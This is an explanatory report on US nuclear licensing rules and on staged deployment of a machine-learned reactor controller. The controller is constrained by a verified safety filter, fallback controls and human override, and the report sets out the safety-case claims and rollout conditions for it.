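The NRC finalised Part 53, its licensing framework for new reactor designs, in March 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework*. Its section *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, published in eCFR, the US government's online copy of the regulations, defines load following as a plant automatically changing its output in response to outside instructions or signals.

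Section 53.740, in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, permits load following only if a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with more cautious setpoints than usual can immediately refuse any demand that could challenge safe operation or that the state of the equipment rules out. Load following is also exempt from the rule that a licensed person must monitor the plant whenever equipment other than the controls affects its power.

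An automated system that rejects demands does much the same job as a reference governor. The section does not exclude a machine-learned system or state how reliable the system must be, so an applicant would have to settle both questions with the NRC. The rule does not apply to today's reactors, which are licensed under older parts of the regulations.

The NRC's large licensing proposal of July 2026 would leave the rules on operators largely unchanged. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, it would amend eight parts of the regulations, but not Part 55, which covers operators' licences. None of its 17 measures concerns remote or autonomous operation.

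Three of the measures could still help a learned controller. Plants could use estimates of accident risk to show that a change under section 50.59 needs no prior approval. Applicants could justify departures from the general design criteria within a licence application, without a separate exemption. And a plant with an NRC-approved programme for validating its models could change some methods of analysis without seeking approval again. The NRC would review the plant's process for validating models instead of each model, which suits simulators that engineers update at every refuelling. That would make the validation programme more important, and the Argonne policy that failed in a better simulator shows how much can depend on validation. The NRC's chairman expects the commission to review the final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

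Part 57, which the NRC proposed in May 2026 for microreactors and similar designs, goes much further. According to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, it would let applicants include features for "off site or autonomous operation" and would adjust operator licensing to match. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. The Federal Register (2026) extends the rules on fatigue, drugs and alcohol to staff at remote control stations. In early November 2026, the American Nuclear Society's *New Reactors* still described Part 57 as a proposal.

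The cost of a crew explains the interest. Keeping four licensed people on duty all year takes about 35,000 hours of work. At $100 an hour, this adds $0.40 per MWh for a 1,000 MW reactor at full power, but $80 per MWh for a 5 MW reactor. No improvement in load following could make up for that difference. A large plant under section 50.54 has to keep its crew, so better operation has to cover the controller's cost.

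Only some reactors would qualify for Part 57, under entry criteria that Devanney quotes in *Part 57*. In a severe postulated accident, nobody outside the site may receive more than 10 millisieverts, roughly the dose from one CT scan of the abdomen, and each reactor may contain at most 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. A case for autonomy based on these criteria depends on how little harm the reactor could do, and gives little evidence of how well the controller keeps to its operating limits. A microreactor could meet the dose criterion and still have damaged fuel or frequent shutdowns.

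### What regulators have said about AI

The British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It recommends that developers begin with established safety engineering, and that the amount of scrutiny depend on the consequences of a failure and on how much autonomy the system has. It also covers the role of people, the design of systems that contain AI, and their management from development to retirement. The paper offers principles but no acceptance criteria, such as how many test runs or what model accuracy would be enough.

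The NRC's strategic plan for AI (2023) includes a scale of autonomy. At level 1 the machine assists human decisions, at level 2 it augments them, at level 3 it decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides without human intervention. Framatome's OAPS, which recommends boron injections to the crew, would be at level 1 or 2. A policy that injects the boron itself would be at level 3, even with a filter.

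The NRC has since raised the subject in its rule-making. *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the NRC asked specific questions about remote and autonomous operation, among other topics, with answers due by 15 June 2026. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that the assumptions behind such operation will help determine whether the rule succeeds or only creates new disputes about its boundaries.

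### What US plants use today

In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that AI tools had been offered to nearly all 94 US reactors during the year and accepted at most of them, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the article. The tools mostly search and draft documents. In August, Atomic Canyon (2026) made its assistant NIVA available to the North American fleet after a six-month pilot. NIVA uses industry documents to answer questions and finds reports of similar events at other plants.

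Equipment AI, a product from Nuclearn (2026), combines live sensor data with maintenance records to help engineers diagnose alarms, but it does not send commands to equipment. The company says several plants use it. ScottMadden's *AI in Nuclear Operations* counts more than 60 AI deployments in the US fleet, in areas such as document search, outage planning and equipment reliability. About 60% are in active use without a measured benefit. Experience with these tools may make managers more comfortable with AI, but it is not evidence that AI can be trusted to control a reactor, because a person can check the tools' answers before anyone acts on them.

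Idaho National Laboratory's much larger PROMETHEUS project aims to demonstrate a reactor "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention", as the laboratory's director, John Wagner, told Congress in January 2026. Power Magazine reports that Nvidia, whose processors run most AI, joined the following month. The partners plan to speed up reactor simulation codes, train large models on government supercomputers, and test AI systems that might connect to live plant data. They will take measurements from a 300 kW research reactor and from MARVEL, a microreactor designed to produce 85 kW of electricity. MARVEL should connect to the laboratory's microgrid in late 2027 or early 2028.

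PROMETHEUS has therefore not yet produced evidence about control, and the reactors that will supply its data are small. The project serves the US Department of Energy's wider plan for AI in nuclear power, which describes workflows with a "human in the loop", so the department and the laboratory may not mean the same thing by an AI-operated reactor.

### Advice, filtered control and autonomy

Some people in the industry want AI only to advise. *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (The Markup, 2025) quotes Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, as saying there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". In October 2026 he still expected people to stay involved in operating plants for a very long time, because of the risks and the regulations. His first customer, the Diablo Canyon plant in California, calls its search tool a copilot, not a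 decision-maker.

A machine-learning system that only advises operators fits the present rules and keeps the crew in practice. But an operator who has followed hundreds of good recommendations may stop checking them, and then a bad one is almost as likely to take effect as it would be if the system controlled the reactor directly. Advice is also too slow for anything that needs a correction every few seconds.

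Many control researchers prefer to let the learned controller act while a verified component checks it. Beja-Battais and colleagues do this with a filter. Jake Farber holds a related view and would confine learning to the supervisory layer. The weakness of this position is that nobody has yet published a complete verification for a core with moving xenon.

Supporters of wide autonomy have small or new reactors in mind. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that US speakers at an IAEA symposium in December 2025 described AI that would design, build and even run power plants. The speakers included Rian Bahran, the Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors. Their case is strongest for a remote microreactor that stays safe without any operator action. Devanney, who favours lighter regulation, is pleased that Part 57 would not automatically outlaw remote operation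 or load following. He doubts much will change in practice, because the NRC would keep wide discretion and its staff would still expect blame for any release.

These positions mostly concern different reactors, so they conflict less than they seem to. A large plant that already has a crew gains little from removing it, and an accident there could do far more harm than one at a smaller plant.

### An outline safety case for filtered control

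In a large pressurised water reactor, a learned policy could propose boron injections and power setpoints, with a predictive filter checking each proposal and PID loops and the crew serving as the fallback. The main claim of the safety case could be that the plant stays within its operating limits at least as reliably as it does under its present crew, and that the controller causes no event outside the safety analysis. The owner needs a record of how often crews break those limits now to support the comparison. Six narrower claims would support the main one.

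1. **The filter contains the plant's real limits.** Engineers trace every number to the current technical specifications, including limits with a time allowance, such as the hour outside the axial band. They repeat this at each refuelling.
2. **Every accepted action leaves a way to stay within the limits.** This needs a proof of recursive feasibility for the filter's model. It also needs measurements of the model's error, taken during power changes, close to the limits and at several points in the fuel cycle.
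3. **The policy cannot bypass the filter, and the filter always decides in time.** The evidence is verified code, separate hardware and tests of the slowest possible decision. If the filter is late, the plant carries on with the last accepted plan.
4. **The fallback can take over from any state the filter allows.** Engineers simulate handovers at every hour of a xenon transient, and crews practise them on the training simulator and then at the plant.
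5. **The protection system can handle any failure of the policy, filter and fallback together.** Engineers analyse the worst combinations of actions that fixed caps on the actuators allow, and check for shared sensors and power supplies.
6. **The other claims stay true.** Monitors compare the plant with the model, and any retraining or change of equipment triggers new tests.

None of these claims depends on the policy being good. A poor policy would cause many rejections and cost money, but the safety argument would still hold as long as the fallback could handle the extra handovers.

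The second claim has the least support today. To prove it, engineers would need a terminal set that includes changing xenon levels, and a model accurate to within the filter's margin. Restricting the claim would make it easier to prove, for example by covering only power changes above 80% power in the first half of the fuel cycle. The fifth claim is closest to what designers already do for conventional controls.

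### From shadow running to closed loop

An owner could introduce the controller in stages, each of which supplies evidence for the next. The conditions in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | Who acts | Condition for moving on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The crew; the controller only records what it would do | One fuel cycle in which the model's errors stay within the filter's margin | Not applicable |
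| Advice | The crew, after reading the recommendation | One fuel cycle, with every rejected recommendation explained | Crews accept deliberately wrong advice in simulator tests |
| Closed loop, 90–100% power | The controller, on schedules the crew has approved | One fuel cycle with no limit broken and every planned handover successful | A broken limit, a failed handover or a model error beyond the margin |
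| Closed loop, full range | The controller, on schedules the crew has approved | A regulator's agreement to automatic requests | As above, or too many rejections |
| Grid signals | The controller, which refuses requests that would break a limit | Not applicable | As above, or one request accepted that it should have refused |

With fuel cycles of 12 to 18 months, the first three stages take three to four and a half years. Several similar reactors could share the shadow stage. If ten reactors ran for a year without a rejection, that would show, at 95% confidence, that rejections occur in fewer than about 0.16% of 48-hour periods, compared with about 1.6% for one reactor. The narrow closed loop is the first stage that exposes the plant to the controller's mistakes.

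The number of rejections that returns the controller to an advisory role has to allow for chance. At the rate in Beja-Battais and colleagues' simulations, the filter would reject about 4.6 plans in 48 hours. If rejections were independent, 12 or more would occur by chance in about one 48-hour period in 350, or once every two years. A plant could therefore set the limit at 12 without many false alarms. Real rejections tend to cluster during difficult manoeuvres, so engineers should set the final number from the plant's own shadow data.

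Reducing the controller's authority should be easier than increasing it. Any shift manager should be able to return the controller to an advisory role immediately, without giving a reason, while a move to the next stage should need a review by people who did not develop the controller. A retrained policy should start in shadow running, even if the old one had worked for years. After refuelling, the controller should stay in shadow running until the crew has mapped the new core and engineers have checked the filter's model against it.
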